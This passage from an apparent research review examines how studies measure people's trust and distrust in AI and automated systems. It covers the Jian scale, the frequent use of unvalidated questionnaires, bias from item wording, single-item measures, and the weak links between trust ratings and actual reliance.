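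A habit of giving high ratings would produce the same pattern, because it raises all four correlations. If the true correlations of positive mood with trust and distrust were 0.29 and −0.29, and the habit added 0.12 to each, the measured correlations would be 0.41 and −0.17. For negative mood, adding 0.07 to true correlations of −0.39 and 0.39 gives −0.32 and 0.46. A modest answering habit could therefore explain the observed differences in size.

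The correlation between trust and distrust also does not show whether the two are distinct or whether item wording separates them. Among people who watched the same video, the estimate is −0.46, or about −0.55 after correcting for measurement error. That is close in size to the 0.56 in Zhang and colleagues' questionnaire about enjoying thinking, where wording produced most of the split.

"The AI has integrity" is close in meaning to the opposite of "The AI is deceptive", but in the exploratory analysis by Scharowski and colleagues, it had a loading of 0.84 on the factor for favourable items and a negligible one on the other factor. This counts against the idea that the first factor is about performance and the second about honesty. It is consistent with both the explanation based on wording and a real difference between trust and distrust.

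The best evidence for a real difference between the Jian scale's favourable and unfavourable items comes from a comparison with a theory-based scale. In four flight-simulator experiments, 129 students rated an imperfect alarm system on the Jian scale and on a scale that Chancey and colleagues had adapted to Lee and See's three qualities of automation: performance, process and purpose. Scores on the two scales were only weakly related. The favourable items predicted ratings of all three qualities to a small or moderate degree, but the unfavourable items predicted none of them.

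If the unfavourable items simply measured trust in reverse, they should have predicted lower ratings of the three qualities. A habit of agreeing could hide this relationship, but only if students differed in that habit about as much as they differed in trust. That is possible, since they all rated the same kind of alarm, but the habit would have to be much stronger than is needed to explain the mood results. The comparison is based on students and a simple warning system, so it may not hold for chatbots or cars.

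It also raises doubts about what the favourable items measure. They agreed much better with another trust scale in the video experiment, at 0.85 overall and about 0.73 after removing the differences between videos. Its items covered trust in the particular situation, whereas those of the scale used in the flight simulator covered qualities that might justify trust. The Jian scale may reflect a person's overall attitude more than their judgement of those qualities.

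An experiment could directly test whether wording explains the split between favourable and unfavourable items. Researchers could randomly give some participants the original Jian scale and others a version in which "The AI is deceptive" becomes "The AI is honest", with similar changes to the other unfavourable items. If the reworded items then correlated almost perfectly with the originally favourable ones, wording would explain most of the split. However, the reworded items might also miss some real distrust, because a person who does not find an AI honest may not suspect it of deception either.

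Scharowski and colleagues propose testing whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. If people with equally low trust behaved differently depending on their distrust, for instance if the more distrustful checked more of a chatbot's answers, the distinction between trust and distrust would be useful whatever the factor analyses show.

Such tests also need better measures of distrust. Scharowski and colleagues called for more distrust items because five may miss important parts of the construct. Peters and Visser (2023) argue in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that researchers still have to create and validate standard measures of trust and distrust as separate dimensions.

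## Reviews of the trust measures that published studies used

Several teams have tested the Jian scale, but many studies of trust in machines use questions that nobody has tested. Reviewers have tried to count how often this happens, using different samples and rules.

Razin and Feigh reviewed 173 experiments. They started with the papers cited in several large reviews and a smaller one by Brzowski and Nathan-Roberts (2019), then followed references until they had 687 records. They kept peer-reviewed experiments in English in which people reported their own trust, which excluded studies that recorded only behaviour or bodily signals. Researchers developed their own questionnaire in 33.7% of the experiments and used the Jian scale in 21.7%. They used a single question in 12.6% and a pair of questions in 12.0%. The categories overlap because an experiment could use only part of a questionnaire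 or combine several.

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, searched three databases for studies from 1970 to June 2020 that measured trust in automation and tested the results statistically. They classed a questionnaire as custom if the researchers using it called it custom, cited no source for it, or had changed a published scale so much that it was no longer the same scale. By this definition, custom questionnaires were the most common way of measuring trust.

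Two reviews covered narrower topics. Vereschak and colleagues (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed studies of people making decisions with AI's help. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed attempts to match people's trust to what a system can do.

| Review | Sample | Literature covered | What the review found |
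|---|---|---|---|
| Brzowski and Nathan-Roberts | 44 articles on people and automation | Published 2019 | 18 articles (41%) used a measure the researchers had defined themselves |
| Kohn and colleagues | Studies that tested a trust measure statistically | To June 2020 | Custom questionnaires were the most common method, often with one item |
| Razin and Feigh | 173 experiments with self-reported trust | To June 2021 | 33.7% of experiments used a questionnaire of the researchers' own |
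| Vereschak and colleagues | 83 papers on decisions made with AI | Published 2021 | 22 papers (26.5%) defined trust |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | 96 papers on calibrated trust | To November 2022 | 16 studies used the Jian scale, and some used a single home-made item |

The reviews agree that home-made measures are common, but their percentages are not directly comparable, partly because whether a measure counts as published or home-made can depend on a citation. Many of the custom questionnaires that Kohn and colleagues found consisted of one question about how much the participant trusted the system. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Lee and Moray asked, "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" Kohn and colleagues doubt that most later researchers copied this question on purpose, but if those researchers had cited the experiment, the same question could have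 counted as a published measure.

It is also unclear how often researchers reuse a whole questionnaire. Razin and Feigh write that over a quarter of the experiments used one of the 50 less popular questionnaires whole. But in a note to the same figure they say that this use could be partial, and later they write that only 17% of the experiments that drew on other questionnaires used one whole. If the 17% figure is right, most researchers who borrow from a questionnaire take only some of its items, which in effect creates a new, untested scale.

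Definitions of trust vary as much as the questionnaires do. In the review by Vereschak and colleagues, the 22 papers that defined trust used 11 definitions, only three of which mentioned vulnerability. A paper that defines trust may therefore describe something closer to confidence.

All these reviews cover older systems. Wischnewski and colleagues finished the latest search on 22 November 2022, a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The counts show how researchers measured trust in alarms, robots, automated vehicles and decision aids, and practice may have changed since.

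### How much evidence the questionnaires had

Razin and Feigh also rated the questionnaires. They identified 62 that researchers had used with participants and published in full, then checked the evidence for each. When a questionnaire's developers had spread their tests over several papers, Razin and Feigh combined those tests.

They gave the top rating to questionnaires whose developers reported a reliability coefficient, checked that their data met its assumptions, and reported a full factor analysis. A full exploratory analysis had to include the sample size, the loadings and a reason for the number of factors, among other details. A full confirmatory analysis had to include RMSEA and at least two other fit statistics.

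Razin and Feigh found no analysis of reliability or validity for 24% of the 62 questionnaires, and only Cronbach's alpha for another 24%. They put all of these, about 30 questionnaires, in the lowest category.

Only 17% of the questionnaires that treat trust as a single construct came with at least some evidence of both reliability and validity, compared with 54% of those that divide it into parts such as competence and benevolence. Developers who claim to measure several constructs usually have to show that the items separate as claimed. Those who claim to measure one may see no need for a factor analysis, although alpha cannot replace it.

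The number of studies that used unvalidated questionnaires grew over the decade before 2021. Razin and Feigh saw signs of a reversal in the last few years of their sample, but it was too early to call this a trend.

These ratings cover only what researchers reported, and a questionnaire with missing evidence may still be sound. Its developers may have lacked the space to report a test or enough participants to run one. But without that evidence, readers cannot tell whether a surprising result reflects people's trust or the wording of the questions.

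A high rating can also be misleading, because a team can carry out every recommended analysis and get poor results, as Razin and Feigh point out. The multi-part questionnaires they list as having sufficient reports of reliability and validity were tested on samples of 30 to 625 people. The questionnaire tested on 30 people covered eight factors related to trust. Even with three items per factor, it would have had 24 items, and Boateng and colleagues' rule of ten respondents per item would have required 240 people.

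A well-documented questionnaire may also contain untested items. Körber's questionnaire on trust in automation has reported evidence of both reliability and validity, but the HRI Scale Database's entry on *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) notes that two items were added after the analysis, so the evidence does not cover them.

The 48% with little or no evidence is a share of questionnaires, not of experiments. If researchers had used each of the 30 poorly documented questionnaires once, those questionnaires would account for 30 of the 173 experiments. If one of them were popular, the number would be much larger. Better documented questionnaires are not reliably more popular. Körber's questionnaire, one of the better documented, appeared in only about one experiment in the sample, as did Kristin Schaefer's 40-item questionnaire about robots.

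### Borrowed questions

Researchers often have to reword a published scale before using it, because its authors wrote it for something else. The supplement to Vereschak and colleagues' review lists eleven questionnaires from studies of people and AI. One has questions about smartphones and satellite navigation, and another has questions about crossing the road in front of a driverless car. Others come from research on online shops and on employees' trust in management.

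One of the eleven is a 1990 scale for judging celebrities who advertise products. People rate the celebrity on 15 pairs of opposites in three groups. The trustworthiness group includes "honest–dishonest" and "reliable–unreliable", which a person could apply to a chatbot. The attractiveness group includes "classy–not classy" and "sexy–not sexy". A team studying a chatbot could sensibly keep the trustworthiness group and drop the attractiveness group, but the original tests were about celebrities, so they could not show what people mean when they call software sincere.

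*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) similarly criticizes studies that apply scales for trust between people to AI with few changes. It also notes that researchers disagree about what emotional trust in AI is. One study, for example, measured it by combining benevolence and integrity. The paper cites Ueno and colleagues (2022) on the need for a unified and valid measure. Researchers still reword items from existing scales. For example, the 2026 study of warnings on health answers reworded items from a scale about legal technology.

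### Trust in software engineering papers

Many software engineering papers mention trust without choosing a scale to measure it. Baltes and colleagues collected 2,670 full papers published from 2022 to 2024 in three leading conferences and two leading journals. They searched the titles and abstracts for the letters "trust" and found 58 matches. Three of these defined trust, and one referred to an established model, Lee and See's.

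The count is rough because a search of abstracts picks up papers in which trust is a side issue and misses papers that measure trust without mentioning it in the abstract. The 55 papers without a definition therefore can't all be counted as failed attempts to measure trust.

Baltes and colleagues also compared software engineering with related fields, using the 50 highest-ranked results of each of six Google Scholar searches in March 2025. After they removed unsuitable articles, the research papers looked like this:

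| Field | Research papers | How they used established models of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Information systems | 24 | All but 4 built on one |
| Human-computer interaction | 24 | 12 built on one |
| Software engineering | 13 | 1 cited the 1995 definition by Mayer and colleagues and used a related model |

Search rank favours well-known articles, so the table may make all three fields look better than they are. However, the reviewers treated the fields alike, and the gap is too large for a few missed papers to explain. The problem also exists outside software engineering. Baltes and colleagues cite a review by Bach and colleagues of 23 studies of trust in AI systems, only seven of which explicitly defined trust.

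Some software engineering papers measure trust by the share of a coding assistant's suggestions that programmers accept. Baltes and colleagues found this measure in papers with co-authors from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have a commercial interest in wider use of these tools. A high acceptance rate benefits the assistant's seller, but the rate may be a poor measure of trust.

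One reason is that automated tests and colleagues usually check programmers' code, so a programmer may accept a suggestion in the belief that these checks will catch any mistake. Baltes and colleagues call this "trust laundering", because weak trust in the assistant turns into strong trust in the checks around it. The harm from a bad suggestion may also appear months later and affect someone else, perhaps after the programmer has left the company, in which case the programmer has little at stake when accepting it.

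Suppose one programmer accepts 70 of an assistant's 100 suggestions and tests each one thoroughly, while another accepts 40 and tests none. The first programmer trusts the assistant more if trust is measured by acceptance, but the second does if it is measured by willingness to skip checking.

Baltes and colleagues do not reject acceptance rates altogether. They cite an argument that the rates may stand in for trust when researchers compare two ways of presenting the same suggestions. The rates can also influence trust. In one study, programmers who were shown their own acceptance rate found it easier to adjust their expectations to what the assistant could do.

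Baltes and colleagues recommend that software engineers measure trust itself by adapting existing questionnaires about ability, benevolence and integrity. This would give the measures a theoretical basis, but anyone who changes the wording would need to check again that the items work. They also concede that no questionnaire can capture the moment when a person takes a risk by relying on an assistant.

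### One survey through three studies of students

Research on programming students shows how a questionnaire can be reused. Shah, Porter and colleagues (*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, 2025) asked 71 students at the University of California, San Diego, how much they trusted GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. Citing Baltes and colleagues, they chose a questionnaire over acceptance rates because acceptance is a behaviour.

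Shah's team took its questions from a survey by Amoozadeh and colleagues, who had modified an earlier survey about trust in automation. Some members of Shah's team had already used the Amoozadeh version in another study. All three studies were outside automation research, and each used the items for a new purpose.

| Study | What was new | What a fresh test would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Amoozadeh and colleagues | The items concerned AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot, and students in the United States and India answered them | The reworded items still measure trust, and students in both countries read them in the same way |
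| Earlier study by Shah's team | Students rated Copilot's code-writing features and its code-explaining features | The items work equally well for both kinds of feature |
| Shah and colleagues (2025) | The same students answered three times | The items keep their meaning as students learn about Copilot |

The comparisons in these studies depend on such tests. Amoozadeh and colleagues found that students in an advanced course trusted AI assistants less than students in an earlier course. The first study by Shah's team found more trust in the features that explain code than in those that write it. Either difference could come partly from students interpreting the same items differently. For example, an item about accuracy might make students consider whether a program runs when they rate code-writing, but whether a paragraph is clear when they rate explanations.

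In the 2025 study, students first answered the trust questions near the start of an 80-minute class. The instructor then explained how language models work, demonstrated Copilot and gave the students a small task to do with it. The students answered again about an hour later, at the end of the class, and a third time after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. Average trust rose over the study.

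The class could have changed how students understood the questions, because it covered non-determinism, the fact that a model can give different answers to the same request. If a survey asks whether Copilot behaves consistently, a student might think of crashes before the class and of varying answers after it. A lower rating would then reflect a better understanding of the question, even if trust had not changed. Students may also have remembered their earlier answers and changed them in the direction they thought the class was meant to produce.

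Shah and colleagues collected some evidence of what the ratings meant by asking students to explain in their own words why their trust had changed. Students mentioned seeing correct code, learning how Copilot uses the surrounding program, and understanding the basics of the technology. Those whose trust had fallen often mentioned wrong suggestions. One would expect these reasons if the ratings reflected trust in Copilot, and they would be odd reasons for a change in mood. Written explanations cannot replace a test of the items, but a small study can collect them easily.

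### Why researchers write their own measures

One practical reason researchers use untested questions is that they may not find a suitable scale. Kohn and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell from even influential theories of trust in automation which measure goes with which part of the theory, so many use their own measure of trust in general. Another reason is that much of the work comes from people who have access to an interesting system but little experience of measuring trust.

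Researchers had 62 trust questionnaires to choose from by 2021, so the complaint that no scale exists is weaker for trust than for newer topics. A stronger complaint is that few of the 62 fit a given system. Razin and Feigh found that different fields use different words for the same things, which makes a suitable scale harder to find.

Time is another reason. At the pace of KUSIV3, about 10 seconds per item, a twelve-item scale takes two minutes. Measuring a person's trust after each of 20 rounds of a task would therefore add 40 minutes with the scale, but just over three with a single item. According to Kohn and colleagues, the Jian scale is long enough that researchers usually give it only at the end of a block of tasks or of the whole experiment.

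Longer interruptions can also change the trust that researchers are trying to measure, because an operator who stops watching an automated system for two minutes loses track of how well it is doing. Some researchers therefore ask only whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last question. The answers show when trust changed, but not how high it was.

Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers often defended single-item measures as easier to use and less intrusive. Some researchers compensated for the weakness of a single item by also recording behaviour or bodily signals. This helps if the measures agree, but a disagreement is hard to interpret. Razin and Feigh cite Körber's warning that answers to such short measures vary a lot when researchers repeat the measure.

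Wischnewski and colleagues note that many scales separate trust in a system's performance, its process and its purpose, but few papers analyse these parts separately. Two papers that did found that the same intervention affected the parts differently. Researchers who use a longer scale but report only one average miss such differences, and so gain less from the scale than they could.

Small samples are the third reason. The studies reviewed by Vereschak and colleagues had a median of 48 participants, and the laboratory studies in Wischnewski and colleagues' review had an average of 72. By the rule of ten respondents per item, 48 people are enough to analyse only four items. If the true correlation between two items is 0.5, about 95% of samples that size will give a correlation between 0.25 and 0.69. This range is too wide to distinguish the correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 that revealed two constructs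 in the earlier chatbot example.

Small samples are a reason to borrow a tested scale rather than write a new one. A team with 48 participants has too few for a proper factor analysis of either, but the borrowed scale comes with evidence from other people's data if the team leaves its wording unchanged.

New items can also have scientific value. If two teams ask about trust in different words and get the same result, the result is less likely to depend on the wording. Razin and Feigh similarly argue that new questionnaires can help confirm the constructs behind older ones. But this requires giving the new and old questionnaires to the same people and comparing the answers.

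### A trial of four questionnaires and a proposal

A published scale can also perform worse than expected. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5, How Reliable Are AI User Studies?*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe preparing a survey about AI chatbots to measure trust, knowledge of AI, fairness and risk. For trust and knowledge of AI, they used published scales that other researchers had validated. For fairness they adapted a scale about treatment at work, and for risk they wrote their own items. They then tested all four on 122 people in the United States.

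| Questionnaire | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | Published scale with 12 items | 47 of the 66 pairs of items had low correlations, and reliability was poor |
| Trust | Published scale with 12 items for "intelligent systems" | Loadings and alpha were adequate, but the items formed three factors instead of the original four |
| Fairness | Adapted from research on organisations | Alpha was adequate, but the original parts of fairness merged into one factor |
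| Risk | Written by the team | Loadings and alpha were good with either one or three factors |

The team discarded the scale for knowledge of AI, although researchers cite it far more often than any other validated scale on that topic. The team's own untested items about risk did better. This is a reason not to choose a scale by its reputation, but it does not show that the team's items were valid, because the team had examined only how the items related to one another, and even meaningless items can do well on that.

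It is also unclear why the fourth trust factor did not appear. The sample had just over ten people per item, and a larger one might have recovered the factor. The original four factors may equally have depended on the people or systems in the first study. In either case, the answers from these 122 people did not support reporting four separate scores.

The fairness scale shows that a scale can lose distinctions when it is adapted. In research on organisations, it separates different aspects of fair treatment, but when people answered the adapted items about chatbots, these aspects could no longer be told apart. A researcher who found an adequate alpha and checked nothing else would have missed this. Tolsdorf and colleagues suspect that other studies that adapted the same scale have the same problem.

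They propose that researchers develop scales together, since doing it well takes a lot of resources and many groups need to measure the same things. The community would first agree on which constructs matter most and on how much a scale must differ between, for example, chatbots and systems that make decisions on their own. It would also keep a shared record of successful and failed attempts to validate scales. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already runs an online collection of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, but the collection has no place to record failed attempts.

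A record of failed tests would correct a bias in the published evidence. If five teams try a scale and only the one that succeeds publishes its test, the next team will find one favourable paper and no reason to doubt the scale. If studies used the same wording, researchers could also combine their small samples. Five studies with 48 participants each would total 240 people, enough for the first survey that Boateng and colleagues recommend, though analysts would still have to allow for differences between the systems.

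The proposal is still an outline. Reporting a failed scale takes time and earns little credit, and Tolsdorf and colleagues leave open what would persuade researchers to contribute to a shared record and maintain it.

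## Experiments that vary the questionnaire or compare it with behaviour

Researchers can test a trust scale by changing the questionnaire and checking whether the ratings change, or by recording what people do and checking whether the ratings predict it. Such experiments can reveal problems that a factor analysis misses. For instance, a factor analysis can't detect that a form raises every answer by the same amount, because the correlations between the items stay the same.

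### Wording that shifts the ratings

Gutzwiller and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in the Jian scale and found that the original form skews answers towards positive ratings. They also found that researchers had used the scale unaltered in at least 100 reports, so the bias may affect many published results.

The harm from a biased questionnaire depends on what researchers conclude from the scores. Suppose the questionnaire adds half a point to every rating. A comparison of two chatbots is still fair, because both gain half a point. But if one chatbot averages 4.3 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, researchers might report that people trust it on balance, even though the average would be 3.8 without the bias.

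Not every data set shows the skew. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of a tool for judging weather hazards in aviation, the scores of 297 people were close to normally distributed. They averaged 4.02 with the baseline level of support and about 4.6 with the moderate and high levels. The scores could still be biased upward, because adding half a point to everyone's score would shift the distribution without changing its shape.

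A better check for upward bias in the scale is to have people rate a system that deserves low ratings. Scharowski and colleagues did this with their faulty chatbot and car, and trust averaged about 2 out of 7. Any upward bias is therefore too weak to hide an obvious failure, though it could still distort ratings of ordinary systems.

The name researchers give a system can also affect ratings. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments that varied the term for a decision-making system. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Replacing "the system" with "the AI" in a published scale may therefore change the ratings, even if the items otherwise keep their meaning.

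### Items that do not suit the system

People can answer an item even if they think it makes no sense for the system in front of them. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2021) had participants read about a non-humanoid robot that helped people escape from a fire. Participants could mark an item as not applicable to this robot or to robots in general, and some did so for items such as "This robot is principled".

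In a second study, which used a humanoid robot that played a game, participants marked items as unsuitable at different rates than in the first. Even the rate of "not applicable to robots in general" differed. That answer should not depend on the particular robot, so participants were apparently judging robots in general by the one they had just seen.

Most questionnaires do not offer this option, so respondents have to give a number. Suppose a questionnaire has four items about a robot's capability and four about its character. Four people rate the robot's capability at 6 out of 7 and think the character items do not apply to it. Their scores depend on how they deal with those items:

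| What the person does with the character items | Answer to each | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out, if the form allows it | None | 6 |
| Marks the midpoint | 4 | 5 |
| Marks "not at all", since a machine has no principles | 1 | 3.5 |
| Reads "principled" as "follows its program" | 6 | 6 |

The four people have the same opinion of the robot, but their scores differ by up to 2.5 points. Unsuitable items can also make a change look smaller. If the robot breaks down and everyone's capability ratings fall from 6 to 2, the score of the person who left out the character items falls by 4 points. The score of the person who marked the midpoint falls by only 2, from 5 to 3, because half of that person's answers stay at the midpoint.

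In Chita-Tegmark and colleagues' data, overall trust scores changed little whether or not people had marked items as unsuitable, which is reassuring for a team that only wants to rank a few robots. But the researchers warned that the scores could still be misinterpreted. For example, an average of 5 might describe only the capability of the fire robot, but both the capability and the character of the game-playing one. Offering a "does not apply" option and reporting how often people use it would at least reveal the problem.

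### One question instead of twelve

A team could avoid unsuitable items by asking a single question, as many already do to save time. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022), from Heriot-Watt University, compared a single question with two validated questionnaires, the Jian scale and the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, in a COVID-19 triage scenario with distinct breaks in trust. All three measures were equally sensitive to the changes in trust.

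Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, found something similar in an experiment with 157 people. Participants planned a semester's courses with a simulated human adviser, who sometimes had an AI assistant. In some versions, the adviser first overlooked an invalid course, but either the adviser or the AI corrected the mistake before the schedule was final. Participants who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less, both on a single 100-point question and on longer questionnaires.

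Large changes are an easy test for a measure, however. Random error makes a difference between two groups look smaller in standard deviations, because it adds to the spread of the scores. To find the difference researchers will observe on average, they multiply the true difference by the square root of the measure's reliability. The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

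| True difference in trust | Reliability 0.9 | Reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 6 people | 9 people |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 71 people | 127 people |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 437 people | 786 people |

When a system obviously fails, even a poor measure detects the resulting change in trust with nine people per group. Experiments that rely on such failures therefore cannot show that a single question detects subtle changes, such as the effect of rewording an explanation, as well as a scale does. If the single question is much less reliable than the scale, researchers who use it need nearly twice as many participants.

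Single questions vary in reliability. Some evidence comes from the short form of the Jian scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. McGrath and colleagues compared how well each of the twelve items correlated with the rest of the scale and with people's intentions to use the system. They chose three of the best, on confidence, reliability and trust, and reworded them to refer to an AI assistant.

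They then ran two more experiments in which each participant read a scenario about a good or bad virtual assistant. The first varied the assistant's performance (182 people) and the second its integrity (180 people). About half the participants answered the full scale and the rest answered the short form. Both versions detected the difference in each experiment.

Alpha for the three items was 0.97 in both experiments, which implies a mean correlation of about 0.92 between items. People therefore gave nearly the same answer three times, and one item alone might have done almost as well. Combining good and bad scenarios accounts for part of this consistency, as it does for the full scale. McGrath and colleagues plan to publish a test of a single-item measure.

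The short form also predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. In the first of the two experiments, its standardised regression coefficient was 0.75, compared with 0.83 for the full scale. In the second, the short form did better. It predicted well partly because the researchers had chosen items that correlated with intentions. Nobody answered both versions, so the experiments do not show whether the two would rank people in the same order.

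Short measures are well suited to detecting a change within one study but much less useful for explaining it. The short form has no items about integrity, but its scores fell both when the assistant was dishonest and when it performed badly. A team that saw such a fall would not know whether to fix the assistant's errors or remove its hidden advertising.

The longer questionnaires in Kim and colleagues' experiment had separate questions about the adviser, the AI assistant and the two as a team. Participants trusted the adviser less after the adviser made mistakes, but they did not trust the AI more when it visibly corrected those mistakes. A single question about "the service" would have combined these judgements.

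These experiments also do not justify comparing the level of trust on a short measure in one study with the level on a longer scale in another. Someone who answers 1 to everything scores 3.5 on the full Jian scale, because some of its items are reverse-scored, but only 1 on the short form.

### Rating a system or one of its predictions

A long scale can be less sensitive than a single question if its items measure the wrong thing. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 predictions each from an AI system that examines images of skin lesions for signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A prediction came with a score for how likely melanoma was, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it.

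Beforehand, the researchers warned one group that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the system's prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions without this warning, and one group saw no examples.

Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Before and after the 15 cases, they also filled in a 30-item scale about the AI system as a whole.

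The warning changed the slider ratings compared with the group that saw no examples. It had no reliable effect on the 30-item scores once the researchers accounted for other differences between participants, such as their general readiness to trust AI. The cases that people happened to see explained 6.4% of the variation in the slider ratings of trust, but 0.2% of the variation in the 30-item scores.

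The 30-item scale had an omega of 0.92 or higher, so poor reliability does not explain this. A more likely reason is that the scale measured a general attitude, which a warning and 15 cases may hardly change. The average score was 3.93 out of 5 before the task and 3.89 after it. The sliders were about the prediction on the screen, which was closer to what the researchers had varied.

Slider ratings of trust correlated at 0.93 with ratings of trustworthiness and at 0.87 with ratings of accuracy. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people may not distinguish the three without help. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus, which may have led people to treat all three sliders as guesses about accuracy. The warning may therefore have changed how accurate people thought the predictions were, with little separate effect on trust.

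Participants also did not have to act on any of the predictions. The experiment compared their ratings with the system's actual performance, but it could not show whether the warning would change what someone does about a suspicious mole.

### How closely ratings follow behaviour

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues had people make decisions with help from AI systems that explained their advice. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed the task. Performance is not the same as reliance, since a person can rely heavily on bad advice, but the result suggests that judging explanations by ratings alone can mislead researchers.

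Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected studies that measured both trust ratings and reliance on automation, meaning turning the automation on or agreeing with its recommendations. As a rough average, the correlation across people was 0.15, so trust explained only about 2% of the differences in reliance.

The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but both extremes came from very small samples. The highest came from six people and is compatible with any true correlation from about −0.24 to 0.96. Two correlations based on 360 people each were 0.30 and 0.09. Some of the variation between studies is therefore due to chance, but the larger samples suggest a weak relation.

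Newer studies report higher figures. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* measured how far dermatologists moved towards an AI system's advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people chose manoeuvres with the help of an automated aid, which displayed its confidence level to half of them. Warren and colleagues measured how often people followed their AI fact-checker.

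| Source | People | Behaviour | Correlation with rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patton | 6 to 360 per correlation | Using automation or agreeing with it | 0.15 on average |
| *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* | 224 | Moving towards the AI's advice | 0.24 |
| Warren and colleagues | 208 | Following the AI's recommendation | 0.43 |
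| *Transparent systems, opaque results* | 42 | Complying with the aid | 0.59 with confidence information, 0.67 without |

Dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to accept correct advice after a wrong first answer, but less likely to keep a correct first answer when the advice was wrong, so more trust is not always better. The article reports that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variation in these two tendencies, but its test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%. The larger figures match the correlations, 0.24 and −0.21, so the article apparently reports correlations as shares of variance.

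The figure from the fact-checking study is hard to interpret. Trust correlated positively with following the AI across all participants, but negatively within each of the three groups that saw different explanations (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This can happen if the groups differ greatly in both trust and reliance. But if group differences explained the same share of the variation in trust as in reliance, that share would have to be about 55%, which would be surprisingly large for a change of explanation. One of the figures may be wrong, unless the two analyses counted agreement differently.

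It is also unclear what the questionnaire measured. Ten months later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported the same correlations but called the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust. If the questionnaire items measure whether people intend to follow the system, the scores are more likely to correlate with following it, and the correlation is weaker evidence about trust.

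The strong correlations in *Transparent systems, opaque results* are harder to dismiss, but with about 21 people per group, the true correlation behind the reported 0.59 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. People who complied more with the aid also made safer manoeuvres. If they rated their trust afterwards, their success may have raised the ratings, in which case reliance led to trust as well as trust to reliance. Patton notes that the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested a similar effect in 1989, arguing that people want to trust what they depend on.

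In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US military aviators worked on several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. They filled in the Jian scale after each of four trials. Their scores had no detectable relation to how long they kept the automation on, how often they turned it on themselves or how often they accepted a prompt to use it.

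Workload and the kind of task did predict use. The aviators accepted prompts more often when their workload was higher, and chose automation themselves more often for tracking a target and managing resources than for the other tasks. But 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use. If the true correlation were 0.3, a simple test on a sample this size would detect it only about one time in five, and repeating the trials with the same people only partly makes up for the small sample.

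Changes in a system can affect trust ratings and reliance differently. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments that varied how reliable an automated system was. As its reliability rose, trust ratings increased twice as fast as people's use of it. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) found the reverse. Participants identified colours with an aid whose accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Their use of the aid followed its accuracy, but trust ratings did not differ between the two groups at any point.

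By the end, both groups had probably seen an aid that was correct about three-quarters of the time. That would explain their similar final ratings if people judged the whole experience, but not why the ratings were also similar earlier, when one group had mostly seen a good aid and the other a poor one. A team that measured only trust would have concluded that the participants had not noticed the change.

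### What a weak correlation says about the scale

The correlations may be weak because trust scales do not measure trust well. Patton counted studies that used any questionnaire about trust at any point in the experiment, so the average correlation of 0.15 includes untested questions and ratings that people gave after they had finished relying on the system. The choice of questions also seems to matter, since specific questions about trusting strangers predicted behaviour better than general ones did in the Harvard trust games.

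Random error in the ratings is unlikely to fully explain their weak correlation with behaviour. To estimate what a correlation would be without random error, researchers divide it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the reliability is 0.9 for the ratings and 0.5 for a record of behaviour, a correlation of 0.15 rises only to 0.22. If the scales are at fault, the main problem is more likely that they measure something other than trust, or trust in something other than the decision people faced.

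The other explanation is that reliance depends on much besides trust, as Lee and See's definition implies. Suppose that how much people use an automated system depends equally on four unrelated things. Their workload and their trust in the system increase use, while the risk and their confidence in doing the job alone reduce it. Even a perfect measure of trust would then correlate with use at only 0.5.

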